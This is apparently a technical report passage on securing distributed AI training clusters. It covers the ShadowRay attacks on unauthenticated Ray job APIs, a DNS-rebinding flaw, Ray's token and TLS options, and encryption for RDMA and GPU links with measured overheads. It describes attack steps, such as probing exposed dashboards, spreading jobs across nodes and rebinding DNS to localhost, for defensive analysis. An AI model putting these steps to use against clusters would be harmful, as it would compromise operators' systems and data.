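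Splitting nodes into smaller, isolated networks limits the damage. In the earlier example of 1,024 nodes that all accept commands from one another, the expected loss was about 656 nodes. If the same nodes run eight separate jobs of 128 nodes, each on its own isolated network, the expected loss falls to about 123. This doesn't help a single job that needs all 1,024 nodes, because its nodes have to be able to reach each other.

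## Ray: an unauthenticated cluster interface attacked at scale

Network isolation protects a cluster only if its operators set it up. Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines. Its developer, Anyscale, assumed a closed network, as PyTorch's developers did, and left authentication off the interface through which users submit jobs. Since 2023, attackers have been taking over Ray clusters that operators left exposed. Ray added built-in authentication for job submission only in late 2025.

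### Two ways into a Ray cluster

A Ray cluster has a head node and any number of worker nodes. The head node tracks which nodes are alive and what processors and GPUs they have. Users mark the Python functions that may run on other machines, and a scheduling process on each node, the *raylet*, starts functions there and fetches the data they need. The nodes exchange these instructions and data mostly over gRPC, a protocol for calling a function on another machine.

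Users instead reach the cluster through a web dashboard on the head node, normally on port 8265. The dashboard includes the *Jobs API*, which accepts an HTTP request containing a shell command and runs the command on the cluster. Before November 2025, Ray ran commands from anyone who could reach the port.

The attackers used the Jobs API. They did not need to read or forge traffic between nodes, because anyone who can submit a job can have Ray distribute it to every machine in the cluster.

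### The ShadowRay campaigns

The missing check on the Jobs API has been in the CVE catalogue since 2023 as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Ray's maintainers dispute the entry. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the maintainers say that Ray isn't intended for use outside a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that running submitted code is a design feature. They therefore released no fix, so users who found the entry in a scan had no safe version to upgrade to.

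Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which later found ShadowMQ. In March 2024 Oligo disclosed that attackers were already using the flaw, and named the campaign ShadowRay. De Yeager's news article, also titled *ShadowRay 2.0*, dates this first wave from September 2023 to March 2024. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters and stole passwords and data from the AI workloads running there.

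On 18 November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun as early as September 2024. To find victims, the attackers sent Ray dashboards a one-line job that made the server contact an address they controlled. This contact confirmed that the server would run their commands. They then submitted larger jobs and, when a job failed, used the error messages in Ray's job logs to correct it.

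The attackers spread within a cluster by getting the list of live nodes from Ray and using an ordinary scheduling option to run a copy of their program on each one. They also used captured clusters to send test jobs to other organizations' dashboards, so the campaign spread from cluster to cluster. One victim had more than a thousand active nodes. On another victim's server, the attackers could access a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets.

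This is the same universal trust as in the earlier 1,024-node example, but here the intruders didn't have to break into a first node. TLS between the nodes would not have stopped them, for the same reason it would not have stopped the pickle attacks.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. Elsewhere in the same report they say over 200,000, citing Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and records which services answer. Both figures count servers that could be reached, whether or not anyone had broken into them. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers, and others may have been behind a proxy that required a password. Oligo confirmed that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, but gave no number. The growth is also uncertain, because Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the new count with "the few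 thousand" of the first investigation but also describe a tenfold increase, which would imply an earlier count of about 20,000.

### A token, off by default

On 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's report, Anyscale announced that Ray 2.52.0 could require every client and node to present a secret string called a *token*. Users had to turn this feature on by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token` before starting the cluster, although Saglam (2025) wrote in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that it would ship as an "opt-out".

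That default received its own CVE number, CVE-2025-34351. Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351* states that an attacker who can reach a default installation of Ray 2.52.0 can still submit jobs and run code on the cluster, and that the vendor planned to turn authentication on by default later. Unlike the disputed 2023 entry, this one had a remedy that operators could apply immediately.

The administrator generates one token and puts a copy on every node and every machine that submits jobs. On a self-managed cluster, the administrator copies the token file by hand, by default to `~/.ray/auth_token`. Ray's cluster launcher can copy the file to the nodes. On Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across machines, Ray's operator software generates a separate token for each cluster and delivers it to the containers.

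According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, clients attach the token to each request, and the receiving server compares it with the one the cluster started with. This applies to both gRPC calls between nodes and HTTP requests to the dashboard. However, developers have to add the check by hand to each new HTTP service, and forgetting it would leave that service open.

Ray's token is a *bearer* secret, so anyone who has it is granted access. Ray sends the token with every request, so an eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection needs to capture only one request to steal it. The HMAC in TensorRT-LLM avoids this weakness because the secret never crosses the network. Ray's documentation warns operators not to expose a cluster to the internet without encryption, even with a token. Still, even an unencrypted token would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers, who were submitting jobs to strangers'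 servers, not intercepting traffic. Ray publishes no overhead figure for the token, but checking a short string should take very little time compared with running a job.

Ray 2.59.0, released on 2 October 2026 and the newest version listed in pepy.tech's *ray*, turns on token authentication by default only for some local clusters. A script that starts its own cluster on one machine gets a token automatically. An operator who starts a head node with `ray start --head` gets authentication only if a token already exists on that machine. Otherwise, Ray logs a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. Running this command on a new server without a token and opening the dashboard to the internet creates the kind of cluster that ShadowRay attacked.

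According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 will require a token on every cluster unless the operator turns authentication off, and a head node without a token won't start. A node whose settings don't match the cluster's will fail to join, with no fallback to an unauthenticated connection. Existing installations won't change until their owners upgrade, which may take some time. The most downloaded version in pepy.tech's latest quarterly figures was 2.56.1, which has token authentication off by default.

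### An attack through the developer's browser

CVE-2025-62593 affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers and had never exposed it to the internet. The maintainers could reasonably say that ShadowRay's victims had ignored the instructions, but it is harder to say that of these developers.

A web page open in the developer's browser can try to send requests to programs on the same computer. To guard against this, Ray rejected job submissions whose `User-Agent` header, which identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. But the web standard lets a page's script change that header, and Firefox and Safari allow it. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), which reproduces Ray's advisory, notes that Chrome was safe only because a bug kept it from following the standard.

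Browsers have a second defence, the *same-origin policy*, which restricts how a page from one site can interact with another. The attack gets around it with *DNS rebinding*. The developer visits a page on the attacker's domain, and the attacker then changes the domain's registered address to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The domain name hasn't changed, so the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site. The page's script then submits a job, and Ray runs it on the developer's computer. A malicious advertisement is enough to start the attack. The same method can reach a Ray cluster on a private company network, because the developer's browser is already on that network.

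The advisory scores the flaw 9.4. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it Important rather than Critical because the victim has to visit a malicious page. Ray 2.52.0 fixed it by replacing the header test with proper checks on where a request came from.

On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to act. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, confirms for Anyscale that the listing is accurate but doesn't describe the attacks behind it.

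A token stops this attack even on an unpatched browser, because the malicious script cannot read or guess it. Saglam recommends using one in development as well as in production. In the same post, Saglam repeats that Ray belongs inside a network boundary and warns that every machine within it is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". But Saglam treats isolation and authentication as complementary, a considerable change from the earlier position that security had to come from outside Ray.

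### TLS between Ray's nodes

Ray has a separate TLS option, off by default, that encrypts gRPC connections and requires both ends to present certificates. The option doesn't cover the dashboard or the Jobs API, which use HTTP, so Ray's guidance is to put a TLS proxy in front of them or encrypt the whole network. It doesn't cover NCCL either, so gradients in a PyTorch training job started by Ray still travel between GPUs unencrypted.

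Ray's *TLS Authentication* warns of a "performance hit" from mutual authentication and encryption. Tests showed a large overhead for small workloads and a relatively smaller one for large workloads, but the guide gives no figures and doesn't describe the tests. This fits the fixed overheads described earlier. If TLS added a hypothetical 5 milliseconds to each task, a 10-millisecond task would take 50% longer, while a ten-minute task would take less than 0.001% longer. Programs that split their work into many tiny tasks can therefore slow down the most.

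In the guide's example for Kubernetes, each node generates its own private key and certificate, then signs the certificate with the private key of the cluster's certificate authority, which is available to every node as it starts. If an intruder obtained the authority's key, the nodes' separate certificates would protect the cluster no better than a shared secret. The guide says the example is only a demonstration and tells operators not to store the authority's key this way in production. It is safer to keep that key on a separate machine that checks each node's request before signing it.

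### One token or one identity per node

Ray now supports a shared token and a certificate for each node. Since version 2.55, it can also identify individual users by passing each token it receives to Kubernetes, which decides whether that user may submit work to the cluster.

| | What a thief can do | How the operator revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token | Pose as any node or user, in every cluster that uses the token | Put a new token on every node and client, then restart the cluster |
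| Certificate per node | Pose as that node | Reject that certificate, or let it expire |
| Kubernetes identity per user | Pose as that user | Delete the user's permission; Ray may accept the token for up to five more minutes |

A stolen token can open more than one cluster because Ray reuses any token it finds on a machine. A developer who starts several clusters from the same laptop may give them all the same token. Tokens never expire, so a copy from an old backup works for as long as any cluster uses that token. Replacing the token interrupts whatever is running. Since everyone presents the same token, administrators can't use it to tell which machine was the source of a leak.

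If each node has its own certificate, the operator can in principle shut out one machine and leave the others running. Ray makes this difficult because its TLS settings include a node's certificate, its private key and the authority's certificate, but no list of revoked certificates. An operator who can't wait for a stolen certificate to expire may have to block the node in the firewall, or replace the authority and reissue every certificate. Short-lived certificates reduce the problem. The training system Agora, described later, similarly gives each node a signed credential that expires.

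The Kubernetes option makes it easy to revoke one user's access, but not one node's. Kubernetes can distinguish between researchers, but in Ray's example configuration all the cluster's containers run under one service account, so every node has the same identity.

Separate identities also do little to limit the damage while someone with a stolen key is still inside. Ray's certificates establish that a node belongs to the cluster, and any node in the cluster can run code on the others. An intruder with one node's key could therefore spread across the cluster as the ShadowRay attackers did. Preventing that would take authorization rules for the work each node may request, which are hard to write because Ray is designed to run arbitrary functions on whichever machine is free.

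## Amazon SageMaker and encryption in the datacentre network

Ray's TLS option doesn't cover gradients. Amazon SageMaker also leaves traffic between training nodes unencrypted by default, but customers can turn encryption on. SageMaker is a managed service in which the customer submits a training job and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, supplies the machines and the network between them. AWS warns that encryption can slow training but doesn't say by how much. The slowdown depends largely on where the encryption runs, because fast clusters bypass the part of the machine that normally encrypts traffic.

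### SageMaker's encryption option

SageMaker runs each job in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a network that AWS separates from other customers' networks. According to AWS's *Protecting Data in Transit with Encryption*, messages between training nodes cross this network unencrypted unless the customer turns encryption on, and so do the service's own commands to the nodes. The commands contain no customer data, AWS notes, but a forged one could still do harm.

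A customer turns the option on with a checkbox or by setting `EnableInterContainerTrafficEncryption` to true. Customers who run jobs in their own VPC must also let the nodes exchange traffic on UDP port 500 and IP protocol 50. AWS doesn't name the encryption protocol, but these requirements suggest IPsec, which uses port 500 for its handshake, IKE, and protocol 50 for its encrypted packet format, ESP.

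AWS calls encryption between nodes best practice in healthcare and suggests the option to customers with regulatory requirements. It warns that training can take longer and cost more, especially in distributed deep learning, depending on how much the nodes communicate. A job on one machine doesn't slow down, and most of SageMaker's built-in algorithms, such as XGBoost, typically don't either. AWS gives no figure for the overhead, so a customer who wants one has to run the same job with and without encryption.

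It is also unclear how the option affects the fastest traffic. Large training jobs on AWS use the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network interface that programs can reach without going through the operating system. According to AWS's *Run Training with EFA*, ordinary TCP traffic leaves each container through the standard interface, and traffic that bypasses the operating system leaves through EFA. IPsec normally runs in the operating system, so it would not encrypt the EFA traffic. AWS doesn't explain whether the option covers EFA in some other way or moves the job to the standard interface.

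Moving a training job from Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) to the standard network interface could slow it considerably, even before any encryption. AWS reported in *Amazon SageMaker now supports Elastic Fabric Adapter for distributed training* (2021) that training the language model BERT on 32 machines was up to 130% faster with EFA than with the standard interface. At that ratio, a ten-hour job would take 23 hours without EFA. GPUs have become much faster in the five years since, which makes a slow network more of a bottleneck.

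Some AWS machines also encrypt traffic to each other automatically, without involving the operating system. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*, the encryption happens in Nitro, the company's own networking hardware, and is authenticated, with 256-bit keys. The supported types include the main GPU machines from P4d to P6 and Amazon's Trainium machines. Both ends must be in the same region and in the same or directly connected VPCs, with no load balancer or similar device between them. AWS's *Data protection*, a guide for high-performance computing, says this encryption covers EFA and doesn't affect performance. AWS publishes no measurement to support the performance claim, and customers can't easily check it because the encryption is automatic and they have no unencrypted run to compare with.

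AWS's SageMaker documents list traffic between nodes as unencrypted and don't mention Nitro, but its documents on the underlying machines describe the same families of GPU machine as encrypting traffic automatically. The SageMaker documents probably describe only the encryption that SageMaker itself adds, whatever the type of machine. If so, a job on recent GPU machines already has hardware encryption, and SageMaker's encryption option adds a second layer to some or all of its traffic. A hospital that has to prove its gradients are encrypted should ask AWS to confirm this.

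Newer features make the hardware layer more important. AWS (2025) introduced controls that let customers enforce encryption across a VPC. AWS's clusters for large training jobs can now also use EFA interfaces that have no IP address, as described in *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports EFA-only network interfaces* (2026). IPsec protects packets between IP addresses, so it cannot protect traffic on these interfaces.

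### Why RDMA is hard to encrypt

Amazon's EFA serves the same purpose as RDMA, which most other clusters use and which bypasses the software that normally runs TLS. To set up an RDMA transfer, a program registers an area of memory with its network card, receives a number called a remote key, and gives the key and the memory address to a peer. The peer's card can then send data labelled with that address and key, and the receiving card writes the data straight into memory, which may be GPU memory.

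InfiniBand, a type of network with its own switches and cables, was built for remote direct memory access (RDMA). RoCE v2 provides the same operations over Ethernet by putting them inside UDP packets. Neither encrypts the data or the remote key sent with it. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which attackers easily hijacked RDMA connections despite the remote keys and packet numbers meant to prevent it. Such an attacker can write into a node's memory, and the operating system's access controls can't stop this because the data bypasses them.

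A cluster could use TLS if it gave up RDMA, but communication would be slower. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer rates of 37.2 Gbit/s with RDMA and 21.6 Gbit/s with TCP between two machines with 40 Gbit/s network cards. The delay for a message was 0.74 microseconds with RDMA and 8.95 microseconds with TCP. Neither test used encryption.

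NCCL has a similar gap between TCP and RDMA. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compares them on pairs of small NVIDIA machines. RDMA substantially reduced all-reduce time for messages from 8 KiB to 1 MiB, the sizes that matter when a model generates text. The comparison is imperfect because the TCP test used a single cable and a different second machine. The researchers' earlier experiments had used TCP only because the software hadn't set up the RDMA network, so NCCL fell back to TCP. An operator who relies on encryption in the RDMA hardware should check for this fallback, since its traffic may take a path that the hardware doesn't protect.

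A cluster can keep using RDMA if it encrypts each message in memory before the network card reads it, or if it encrypts in the card or on the cable. Encrypting in memory still requires a processor to handle every byte, so most recent designs encrypt in the network hardware.

### Five ways to protect the network

| | Where the keys are | What a switch can read | How stored keys grow | Status in 2026 |
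|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | At both ends of each cable, including in switches | Everything | Fixed number per cable | Common between datacentres; available for AI networks |
| IPsec | In each machine's operating system or network card | IP addresses, packet sizes and timing | Two keys per peer | Mature; in use for RoCE |
| WireGuard | In each machine's operating system | The same, plus the tunnel's UDP ports | A table entry per peer | Mature, but for ordinary traffic only |
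| PSP | One master key in the receiving card; sending keys in the card or main memory | IP addresses, PSP's own header and any other headers left open | Fixed for receiving; one per connection for sending | In production at Google; Linux supports it for TCP |
| Ultra Ethernet | In each network card, with a key that the whole group shares | IP addresses and any other headers left open | One key per group | Published standard; circuit designs on sale |

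**MACsec** encrypts Ethernet traffic on one cable at a time. A switch decrypts each packet as it arrives and encrypts it again before sending it on, so anyone who controls a switch can read all the traffic passing through it, though tapping a cable reveals little. To get keys, the devices at the two ends start from a shared root key. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026), which covers networks inside cars, explains that this root key can come from an exchange such as EAP-TLS, in which devices present certificates, or from a secret installed in advance. The devices then elect a key server, which generates the short-lived keys that protect the data, as *Versatile Quantum-Safe Hybrid Key Exchange and Its Application to MACsec* (2025) describes. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, MACsec is used mainly on the long optical links between datacentres,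 where manufacturers have begun to build it into the optical modules.

**IPsec** encrypts traffic from one host to another, so the switches between them never need a key. The hosts authenticate each other and agree on keys through IKE. Each pair needs one key for each direction, so in a cluster of 1,024 nodes that all talk to each other, every node would store 2,046 keys. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) assumes 256 bytes for each entry. At that size, the keys would take up about half a megabyte on each node, which is manageable for one training cluster. But Google wanted a separate key for every connection between programs, and ten million connections would need 5 GB, far more than an affordable network card can hold.

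IPsec can also fail without anyone noticing. Sovereign Cloud Stack, an open-source cloud project, built a prototype that used IPsec to protect traffic between customers' virtual machines. The project's *End-to-End Encryption between Customer Workloads* reports that the first version could send data unencrypted if an IPsec tunnel broke. The engineers proposed a separate subnet that existed only inside the tunnels, so that a broken tunnel would stop the traffic. In a later version, operators had to renew the certificates themselves and risked downtime when one expired.

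**WireGuard** is simpler to run. Each machine has a public key, and an administrator gives it a table of its peers' public keys and the IP addresses each peer may use. The table determines which key encrypts an outgoing packet and whether to accept an incoming one. Kubernetes networking tools such as Cilium and Calico can set up WireGuard between machines automatically. WireGuard suits control messages like those of PyTorch's TCPStore, but it doesn't encrypt RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system.

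**PSP** is Google's solution to the memory problem. The receiving card holds one master key that software can't read. To open a connection, the card derives a new key from the master key and an identifier, and the receiver passes the new key and the identifier to the sender. The sender puts the identifier in every packet, so the receiving card can derive the key again when the packet arrives. The receiving card therefore needs the same amount of memory for ten connections as for ten million. The sender still has to store a key for each connection, but it can keep these in main memory and give its card the right key with each packet.

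PSP doesn't define how the receiver sends the new key safely. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* suggests starting with a TLS handshake and then switching to PSP if both ends support it. PSP can in principle protect any kind of traffic, but Linux supports it only for TCP and only with suitable network cards, so a standard Linux cluster can't use it for RDMA yet.

**Ultra Ethernet** is an industry standard for AI and scientific clusters that includes a replacement for RoCE. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025. Its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) date the latest revision to July 2026. The standard's optional security layer works on groups of network cards called secure domains. A management service gives every member of a domain the same key. In the mode designed for distributed computing, each sender combines that key with its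 own address to derive its encryption key. Receivers can do the same calculation, so pairs of nodes don't need separate handshakes.

*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) gives a limit of between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets for one key, depending on the security assumptions. A card that sends 4,096-byte packets at 800 Gbit/s would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes. If 1,024 of these cards all encrypted directly with the shared key, they would reach the upper limit in about a second. The standard therefore lets senders derive new keys automatically as their packet count rises.

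Switches still need to read the addresses on encrypted packets to route them. A congested switch may also mark a packet, or cut off its contents and forward only the header, which prompts the receiver to request the data again. The receiver can't authenticate these changes. An attacker who controls a switch could use them to slow traffic, but could also just drop packets.

Ultra Ethernet's security layer is much less established than its specification. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, which promotes circuit designs from the company Rambus, describes encryption engines that run at up to 1.6 Tbit/s, but manufacturers would have to build these into future network cards. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026), a presentation from the chipmaker Broadcom, lists MACsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's group keys as options for connecting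 AI machines across a datacentre. RoCE will remain in use alongside Ultra Ethernet for some time, so cards that support both will need IPsec as well.

### What researchers have measured

**Early work encrypted messages in software.** Scientific programs often communicate through MPI, a standard that, like NCCL, provides collective operations. *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) added AES-GCM to two MPI libraries, one for Ethernet and one for InfiniBand. Its version of all-to-all encrypts each outgoing piece, runs the ordinary operation on the encrypted data and decrypts what arrives. RDMA still works because the network card handles only encrypted data. The work left out key distribution.

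They treated all-gather, in which every node contributes a piece of data and receives everyone else's, in the same way. Most of the work is decryption. With eight nodes that each contribute 32 MB, each node encrypts 32 MB and decrypts 224 MB. Decryption takes about as long per byte as encryption, so at the 13.9 GB/s ceiling used earlier, one core would spend 2.3 milliseconds encrypting and 16.1 decrypting.

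The researchers didn't add encryption to all-reduce. It is harder to protect this way because each node has to add its own numbers to those it receives, and it can't add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM. In a ring of eight nodes, each chunk goes through seven rounds of encryption, decryption and addition before the sum is complete. After that, a node can encrypt the finished chunk once and the others can pass it along unchanged.

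*CryptMPI* (2020) aimed to speed up this kind of software encryption by using several processor threads at once. Its tests included a 100 Gbit/s InfiniBand cluster and a standard set of scientific benchmarks. These studies are now mainly of historical interest. At the 13.9 GB/s ceiling, one modern core could just about fill that 100 Gbit/s link, but filling an 800 Gbit/s port on today's fastest cards would take more than seven cores at each end.

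**For large messages, hardware can encrypt at the full speed of the link.** Heer and colleagues built an RDMA network card from a reprogrammable chip, and it still filled a 100 Gbit/s link after they added AES encryption. When a 16-core server processor did the encryption instead, throughput reached only about 29 Gbit/s, even for transfers of a gigabyte. That is far below what 16 cores could reach at the ceiling of 13.9 GB/s each, so a processor's peak encryption speed is a poor guide to its speed on network traffic. Part of the difference arose because the test made the processor wait for a signal before starting each transfer, so the result probably overstates the advantage of hardware.

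Bångsbo and colleagues tried encrypting RDMA traffic inside a programmable switch, to protect machines with ordinary network cards. The switch had no encryption circuits, so each packet had to pass through it ten times for every 16 bytes of data. Throughput peaked at 1.9 Gbit/s with 128-byte packets, about a twentieth of what the same machines achieved without encryption. With 256-byte packets, the switch lost 18% of them even at 0.03 Gbit/s. A 4,096-byte packet, a common size for RDMA, would need 2,560 passes. These speeds are too low for training, although the researchers consider the approach viable for production. The approach also leaves the cable between the machine and the switch unprotected.

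Hardware encryption adds very little delay to small messages. Heer and colleagues report an extra 25 nanoseconds, or ten cycles of the card's clock, though ten cycles at their stated 250 MHz would take 40 nanoseconds. Either figure is far below the 3 to 6 microseconds that software needs to set up an encrypted transfer. In the earlier ring of 1,024 nodes, 40 nanoseconds each for encryption and decryption would add about 0.16 milliseconds per all-reduce, compared with 6 to 12 milliseconds for the software setup.

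Both of these RDMA designs used AES in its simplest mode, ECB, which shouldn't be used to protect real traffic. ECB can't detect tampering, and it encrypts identical 16-byte blocks identically, so a long run of zeros in a gradient would show up as a repeating pattern. Authenticated encryption would take somewhat longer, because the receiver has to wait for the tag at the end of a packet before it can trust the contents. At 100 Gbit/s, a 4,096-byte packet takes a third of a microsecond to arrive.

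Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh report results from a real deployment at Google, where software encryption of calls between programs used about 0.7% of the company's processing power and moving the work to network cards with PSP saved 0.5%. Those figures are averages over everything Google runs, and most of its machines don't spend their time exchanging gradients. They also report three times the throughput for 1 MB calls, but that came from combining PSP with a method that avoids copying data, so it doesn't show the effect of encryption alone.

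Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a large training job across many machines, using NCCL over RDMA, with one of these network protections off and then on, which would settle the question for training. Asad and Grunseid compared training with and without encryption, but only inside a single server. Results from network hardware suggest that the overhead can be small if the card encrypts as fast as it sends, but Heer and colleagues note that the encryption circuits in NVIDIA's BlueField network cards couldn't keep up with the cards' full bandwidth.

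### A tunnel between machines doesn't identify a program

Suppose node A runs a training job and also, without its owner's knowledge, a malicious Python package. IPsec or WireGuard encrypts packets from both programs in the same way. When the package connects to the TCPStore on node B, B can verify that the connection came from A but not which program opened it. If B refuses connections from outside the tunnel, the tunnel keeps out machines that have no key, but like network isolation, it doesn't stop an attacker who is already on A. With MACsec, B can verify even less, because MACsec only proves that the packet came from the switch at the other end of B's cable.

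PSP can be more precise. Linux attaches each key to a single TCP connection, and if the two programs start with their own TLS handshake, each can check the other's certificate before they switch to PSP. Until the switch is complete, an attacker on the route can alter TCP's sequence numbers and remove the beginning of the protected data without either side noticing. The kernel's developers advise programs that need to prevent this to send a special message marking where the protected data starts.

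Ultra Ethernet lets an operator separate jobs by giving each its own secure domain. Its memory access rules also use a job identifier. Within a domain, however, every member has the shared key and can derive any other member's key from that node's address. An attacker who extracts the shared key from one node can therefore impersonate all the others, as with the shared HMAC key in TensorRT-LLM. To shut the attacker out, the management service has to issue a new key to every remaining member.

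In all of these schemes, a machine's administrator can read the data before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Sovereign Cloud Stack's engineers assumed their administrators were trustworthy. A customer who rents GPUs from an unfamiliar provider may not want to assume this, and would then need encryption to begin inside hardware that the provider can't read.

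## Data-parallel training with every GPU-to-GPU message encrypted

A customer who doesn't trust the provider can rent processors and GPUs with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without being detected. Data is then exposed only when it leaves that area, which happens constantly in distributed training because the GPUs exchange gradients. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated how much encrypting every exchange would slow training. With four GPUs, training took about eight times as long on average and more than forty times as long in the worst case. These figures come from software that imitated the encryption, and real hardware has since performed far better.

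### Trusting only the chips

The study uses the threat model of NVIDIA Confidential Computing, the TEE that NVIDIA introduced with its H100 GPU. The attacker controls all the software on the host machine, including the operating system, and can physically probe the connections inside the server. The customer trusts only the processor package and the GPU packages, which include the GPUs' memory. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the host. The model excludes side-channel attacks, such as inferring secrets from timing.

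PCIe, which connects the processor to each GPU, and NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, both lie outside the trusted packages, so all data sent over them needs authenticated encryption. Each pair of chips that communicates shares a key.

### Counting the encryption in a ring

Suppose *n* GPUs average a gradient of *S* bytes with the ring all-reduce described earlier. This takes 2(*n*−1) steps, half to add up the chunks and half to distribute the results. In each step, each GPU encrypts the *S*/*n*-byte chunk it sends and decrypts the one it receives. Each GPU therefore encrypts 2*S*(*n*−1)/*n* bytes in total and decrypts the same amount.

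With four GPUs and a 1 GB gradient, each GPU encrypts 250 MB and decrypts 250 MB in each of six steps, for a total of 1.5 GB encrypted and 1.5 GB decrypted. That takes 12 cryptographic operations per GPU, or 4(*n*−1) for *n* GPUs.

| GPUs | Steps | Chunk size | Operations per GPU | Encrypted per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 500 MB | 4 | 1 GB |
| 4 | 6 | 250 MB | 12 | 1.5 GB |
| 8 | 14 | 125 MB | 28 | 1.75 GB |
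| 1,024 | 2,046 | 1 MB | 4,092 | 2 GB |

The number of operations keeps growing with *n*, while the number of bytes levels off just below 2*S* each way. If every operation has a fixed cost *e* and the GPU encrypts or decrypts *C* bytes a second, one all-reduce costs each GPU

4(*n*−1)*e* + 4*S*(*n*−1)/(*nC*)

seconds of cryptographic work. Large rings are therefore expensive mainly because of the first term, the fixed costs.

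Lee and colleagues have each GPU decrypt a finished chunk and encrypt it again for the next GPU. If the whole group shared one key, the GPUs could pass finished chunks along without encrypting them again. This would cut each GPU's encryptions and decryptions from 12 to 10 with four GPUs and from 28 to 22 with eight.

### Imitating the encrypted links

NVIDIA had not publicly released drivers for distributed training inside a single confidential virtual machine, so the researchers implemented the encryption themselves, using OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library, on the CPU and custom CUDA programs on the GPUs. They say they studied H100s, but the paper doesn't name the machine that ran the multi-GPU tests.

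The researchers checked this setup against a real H100 in confidential mode. ResNet, BERT and GPT took 607, 422 and 183 milliseconds per training iteration (one batch and one update) in the setup, and 601, 415 and 187 on the real hardware. The times are close, but a single GPU exchanges encrypted data only with the processor, so the comparison didn't test the GPU-to-GPU encryption, which accounts for most of the reported slowdown.

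The H100 doesn't encrypt NVLink, so no H100 system could have tested training with encrypted NVLink traffic. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's first software releases gave each confidential virtual machine only one GPU, and a later mode called Protected PCIe added support for several. Lee and colleagues explain that this mode is fast because it assumes that NVLink and its switches are secure, and that it works only with a fixed group of eight GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that customers who don't accept that assumption have to send data between H100s through the host.

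The imitation also had a handicap that hardware encryption avoids, because it ran on the same GPU cores that train the model. Computing the authentication tags was a particular problem. AES-GCM can encrypt all the 16-byte blocks of a message in parallel, but the usual way to compute the tag works through them in order, multiplying a running value by a secret number *H* at each block. Lee and colleagues split each message into several shorter chains to get around this. The calculation doesn't have to be serial, though. For blocks *X*₁ to *X*ₘ, the running value ends up as

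*X*₁*H*ᵐ + *X*₂*H*ᵐ⁻¹ + … + *X*ₘ*H*

so a chip that has stored the powers of *H* can compute many terms at once and add them up afterwards.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates very roughly that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic, at 900 GB/s, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. The estimate assumes the chip's peak speed, which it reaches only in matrix multiplication, so encrypting with ordinary GPU programs would take a larger share. Even so, a fortyfold slowdown probably comes more from how the researchers had to encrypt the data than from encryption itself. On newer GPUs that encrypt NVLink in hardware, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of only 10 to 13% for training in 16-bit precision.

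### The results and the revision

The experiments covered seven models: GraphSAGE, which works on graphs such as networks of products; two ResNet image classifiers; and two sizes each of the language models BERT and GPT-2. Each GPU processed 1,024 examples per iteration for GraphSAGE and ResNet, and 128 for BERT. For GPT-2 it processed only one, because the model's size left little memory for more.

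With two GPUs, encryption made an iteration take 1.61 times as long for GraphSAGE and 16.78 times as long for GPT2-Large. With four, the slowdown ranged from 1.85 times for GraphSAGE to 41.64 times for GPT2-XLarge and averaged about 8 times, though one passage gives 42.36 times for GPT2-Large, slightly above the stated maximum. With eight, the average slowdown was 11.7 times. GPT2-XLarge took 81.8 times as long and spent 98.8% of its time on the encrypted exchanges.

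These averages are probably geometric means, which give extreme values less weight. They can't be arithmetic means, because with four GPUs the two GPT-2 models alone would bring the mean of all seven to at least 12.

Lee and colleagues published the first version in January 2025. The latest version reports the same maximum slowdown with four GPUs, 41.64 times, but raises the average from 8 to 8.68 times. It also adds a remedy that reduces the slowdown to 3.03 times.

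Encrypted GPT-2 iterations took 2.9 times as long with four GPUs as with two, and 6.6 times as long with eight. This suggests that the time depended mainly on the number of cryptographic operations, which would grow 3 and 7 times, rather than the number of bytes, which would grow only 1.5 and 1.75 times. Each operation took almost the same time, even though the chunks should have been half and a quarter as large. Either the fixed overhead of each operation dominated, or the imitation didn't make the encrypted chunks smaller as the number of GPUs grew. In the second case, the study would overstate the slowdown from larger rings even for software encryption.

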